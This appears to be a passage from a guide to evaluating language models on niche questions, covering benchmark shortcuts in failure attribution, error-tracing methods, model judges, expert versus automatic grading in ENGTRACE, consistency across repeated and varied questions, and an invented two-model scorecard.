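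Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found such clues in recent tests in which a model must identify the step that made an agent fail. In one part of the Who&When Pro test, the logs contained no reasoning after the planted error. Choosing the last step with any reasoning was right 99.7% of the time, while GPT-4.1, which read the logs, was right 58.8% of the time. Small models trained on the test's labels scored at least 99.7%. When the researchers added some relevant reasoning after the error, those models' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points.

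In another test, called AFTraj, a simple program that used only the words in the current turn tied with GPT-4.1 at 50.3%. The program did better on planted errors (66% compared with 48%) and much worse on the agents' own mistakes (20% compared with 55%). The two tied only because about two thirds of the errors were planted. Evaluators should therefore report results for planted and natural errors separately, and check how well a program does when it is given only one step at a time.

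### Where an error enters and where it shows

A checker can also blame the wrong step, because an error may look plausible until a later step. In the constructed jade lizard answer, a checker reading from the top might accept the false claim of no upside risk and first object to the advice to open ten positions, which is wrong only because it relies on that claim.

*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces PRO, a method for tracing an error back to its source. A model judges whether each step follows from the earlier ones and whether the next step can follow from it. If only the second check fails, the model splits the two steps into smaller ones and checks again. It then lists up to five possible sources of the error, rewrites each in turn to see whether the inconsistency disappears, and picks the most likely one.

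The table compares PRO with a method that only checks steps in order. The school mathematics problems come from ProcessBench, and the medical errors were planted.

| Material and model | Sound solutions passed, in order | First errors located, in order | Sound solutions passed, PRO | First errors located, PRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B | 97% | 71% | 91% | 77% |
| School mathematics, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 95% | 80% | 95% | 81% |
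| Medicine, Qwen2.5-72B | 80% | 29% | 72% | 38% |
| Medicine, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 59% | 34% | 49% | 42% |

PRO located more of the errors, but in medicine it also rejected more sound solutions, so some of its advantage may come from raising objections more readily. A test on adding up triangles of numbers, where the researchers could control the length of the chain, gives better evidence for their explanation. PRO scored one point lower than checking in order on the smallest triangles and ten points higher on the largest (57% compared with 47%). We would expect this if errors in longer chains tend to become visible further from where they were made.

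The models tested are older, and today's best would probably do better. But the same models that found most first errors in school mathematics found fewer than half in medicine, so a grader's results on mathematics are weak evidence that it can grade specialised answers.

### Models as judges

Evaluators increasingly ask a language model to grade the steps. *C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) tested three models from 2025 on 450 solutions to competition mathematics problems. People had marked every step in these solutions as correct, and Mittal and Arike then replaced one step near the middle of each with a plausible one that did not fit the argument. For example, "5! = 120" might become "4! = 24", which is true but not what the solution needs.

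In one task, the judge saw the solution up to a given step and decided whether that step followed. In another, it read the whole solution and had to find the error, if there was one.

| Judge | Bad step rejected | Good step rejected | Faulty solution flagged | Sound solution flagged | Faulty step named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 83% | 11% | 89% | 55% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 95% | 30% | 88% | 49% | 56% |
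| o4-mini | 92% | 10% | 94% | 40% | 68% |

The judges were fairly good at assessing one step but raised many false alarms on whole solutions. If 100 of 1,000 solutions contained an error, a judge with o4-mini's rates would flag 94 of the faulty solutions and about 364 of the 900 sound ones, so only about one flag in five would be right. The judges were more useful for locating errors. When they flagged a faulty solution, the step they named was within two steps of the error 76% to 81% of the time, so a person can use it to decide where to start reading.

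Like human readers, the judges often missed omissions. Mittal and Arike deleted 70% of the steps from the middle of each solution and asked for a completeness score from 0 to 4. The judges' average scores ranged from 2.9 to 3.3, compared with 2.2 for a reference grader that had access to the missing steps. But the reference grader was itself GPT-4.1, so this is weaker evidence than the results on planted errors.

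A judge should have a reference answer whenever possible. Gull and colleagues cite research showing that without one, model judges agree with experts mainly on questions the judges can answer themselves. On niche subjects, a judge may have the same gaps in knowledge as the model it is grading.

### How engineers and automatic graders compared

In ENGTRACE, each problem comes from a template, a short program that picks realistic numbers and calculates the answer and every intermediate quantity. Gull and colleagues call these intermediate quantities milestones. A grading program can look for them in a model's solution instead of judging its prose.

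To test their graders, the researchers had 15 experts, three from each of five branches of engineering, label 300 solutions written by five models. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which was 0.97 for final answers, 0.88 for milestones and 0.78 for individual steps. Kappa is not the percentage of cases in which experts agree. It corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

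For example, if two experts each mark 90% of steps as correct, they would agree on 82% by chance. If they agree on 90%, kappa is 0.08/0.18, or only 0.44. A kappa of 0.78 is therefore good agreement, but the experts still split on 255 steps. When experts relabelled some solutions without seeing their earlier labels, they agreed with themselves at 0.83 on a similar scale, so some of the disagreement probably comes from individual experts being inconsistent.

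The automatic graders did best when they could check for a known value. The program that checked final answers agreed with the experts' verdicts on 93% of solutions. Milestone matching had an F1 score of 0.93, where 1 means crediting exactly the same milestones as the experts. Adding a model judge for unmatched milestones raised this to 0.96. These figures may be slightly too high because the researchers used the same solutions to choose most of the programs' settings.

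Finding wrong steps in solutions with right answers was much harder. A model judge combined with a program that recalculated the displayed arithmetic found only 36% of them. The best of three reward models trained to score steps ranked them fairly well (AUROC 0.83), but three quarters of its warnings about these solutions were false. In another grading design, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each accepted at least 90% of the wrong steps they reviewed from the four stronger models. The judges in C2-Faith did far better on single steps, perhaps because planted contradictions are easier to notice than ordinary slips.

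The researchers also planted 60 misstated rules or formulas without changing any numbers. The programs that check numbers missed all 60, and four model judges flagged at most about a third of them as errors. The jade lizard's false rule could go undetected in the same way if a test covered only the credit and the downside break-even. A better test would also cover the profit at 120 or the condition under which a rally is harmless.

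### Scientists grading answers about their own papers

Few people are better placed to grade an answer about a paper than someone who wrote it. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026), ten scientists recruited through NASA's Langley Research Center each chose three of their own papers and wrote 12 questions about them. Mixtral 8x7B, an old open model, answered the questions using passages retrieved from the papers. The scientists first commented freely on the answers and then went through a checklist of error types.

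Without the checklist, all ten scientists noticed places where the model had misunderstood a paper, but only one noticed invented citation details, after seeing errors in their own name. With the checklist, eight identified such details according to the study's table, though its text lists only five. The scientists always used the checklist second, so rereading may explain part of the improvement. Even so, their expertise in the subject did not lead them to check references, so evaluators should tell graders exactly what to look up.

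Experts also caught errors that a technical reviewer missed. In an earlier stage, the team's model developer criticised one answer about testing a microphone array for lacking detail, but the expert recognised that it left out the main test and got the order of the tests wrong. Evaluators should use both kinds of grader where possible.

### When there is no key and experts disagree

A calculation or a public register can settle some niche questions that have no published answer. For the others, an evaluator needs several experts, who should answer independently before seeing the model's answer so that it can't influence them. In ENGTRACE, the experts solved an example of each problem by hand before seeing the official solution.

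If experts disagree, the evaluator should find out why. Gull and colleagues asked for a written reason for every step an expert marked wrong, and had experts resolve disagreements without seeing who had given which label. Sometimes experts disagree because the question is flawed. Of the 150 problem templates, 22 were initially rejected by at least one expert, and the researchers revised templates where the objections were justified. Two later revisions added information that the answer depended on, such as the properties of a material. It took six rounds for all three experts assigned to each template to approve it.

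Other disagreements reflect a real dispute in the field, and a majority vote would hide it. Suppose experts agree on 80 of 100 questions, and a model gets 60 of those right. On the other 20, one expert would accept 6 of its answers and another would accept 14. The model's accuracy is then between 66% and 74%, and the evaluator should report that range. Another model that scores 70% is not clearly better or worse. The best answer to a disputed question may describe the dispute, so the grading instructions should give credit for that.

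Agreement among several models can't replace experts, since models often share mistakes. But evaluators can still find errors without an answer key by checking whether a model's answers contradict each other.

### Why one score is not enough

Asking each question several times shows whether a user can trust a type of answer that the model has got right before. A model that answers 97% of questions correctly on a single try might always fail the same 3%, or it might have a 3% chance of failing any question. If the evaluator asks every question four times, the model gets 97% of them right every time in the first case, but only about 89% in the second.

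Changing a question's details can expose a model that has learned a rule but not when it applies. An evaluator could write four versions of the jade lizard question, two in which the credit covers the width of the call spread and two in which it does not. A model that always answers "no upside risk" would get only two of the four right.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, used both repeats and variants in a test of 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many in the foreground have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, an original and three close variants. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on single tries, and they succeeded at least once in every family. But they averaged only 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeats and variants.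 The best consistent score was 92.4%, which Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, attributes to GPT-6.2 Astra.

These figures do not directly apply to specialised questions. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had failed it in four tries, so models should do better on ordinary easy questions. Also, nearly three quarters of the wrong answers came from questions about images.

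ENGTRACE shows a similar gap on technical problems posed in text, using 15 versions of each problem template. GPT-5.4 mini and Muse Glimmer 30B, an open model from Meta, both scored 96.9% on final answers, but GPT-5.4 mini solved every version for 72% of the templates, while Muse Glimmer did so for 81%. If the failures had been spread at random, both figures would have been about 62%. Both models' mistakes were therefore concentrated in certain templates, and Muse Glimmer's were more concentrated than GPT-5.4 mini's.

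### A scorecard for 100 niche questions

In this invented example, an evaluator puts 100 niche questions to two models and checks the answers against an agreed key. She then asks each question three more times in new conversations: once unchanged, once reworded, and once with details altered so that the correct answer changes. She also finds the first wrong step in each wrong answer and checks the right answers for wrong steps.

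| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong | 35 | 10 |
| Abstained | 5 | 30 |
| Coverage (questions answered) | 95% | 70% |
| Selective risk (wrong answers out of answers given) | 35/95 = 37% | 10/70 = 14% |
| Right on all four tries | 36 | 54 |
| Consistency (right every time, out of those right at first) | 36/60 = 60% | 54/60 = 90% |
| First error is a false fact | 21 | 1 |
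| First error is a rule whose condition fails | 8 | 2 |
| First error is a calculation | 6 | 7 |
| Right answers that contain a wrong step | 9 | 3 |

Both models answer 60% of the questions correctly, but more than a third of the answers Model A gives are wrong, compared with one in seven of Model B's. Any penalty for wrong answers would therefore put B ahead. B's right answers are also more likely to stay right when someone asks again. Model A might still suit a researcher who wants a suggestion for nearly every question and will check them all.

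In most of A's wrong answers, the first error is a false fact, so the evaluator could try giving A a search tool or a reliable database. In most of B's, the first error is a mistake in calculation, so a tool for running code may help more. She should then repeat the test, since a new tool can introduce new errors.

With only 100 questions, some of these differences could be due to chance. The usual 95% confidence intervals for selective risk are about 28% to 47% for A and 8% to 24% for B, so B very probably makes fewer errors per answer. But B gave only ten wrong answers, too few to be sure that calculation is its main weakness.

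The evaluator should also compare the models at the same coverage. If A gives a confidence level with each answer, she can discard the 25 answers with the lowest confidence. In the best case, all 25 are wrong, leaving A with 60 right answers and 10 wrong ones, the same as B. If A's confidence levels are unrelated to correctness, about 16 of the discarded answers will be right and its selective risk will stay near 37%.
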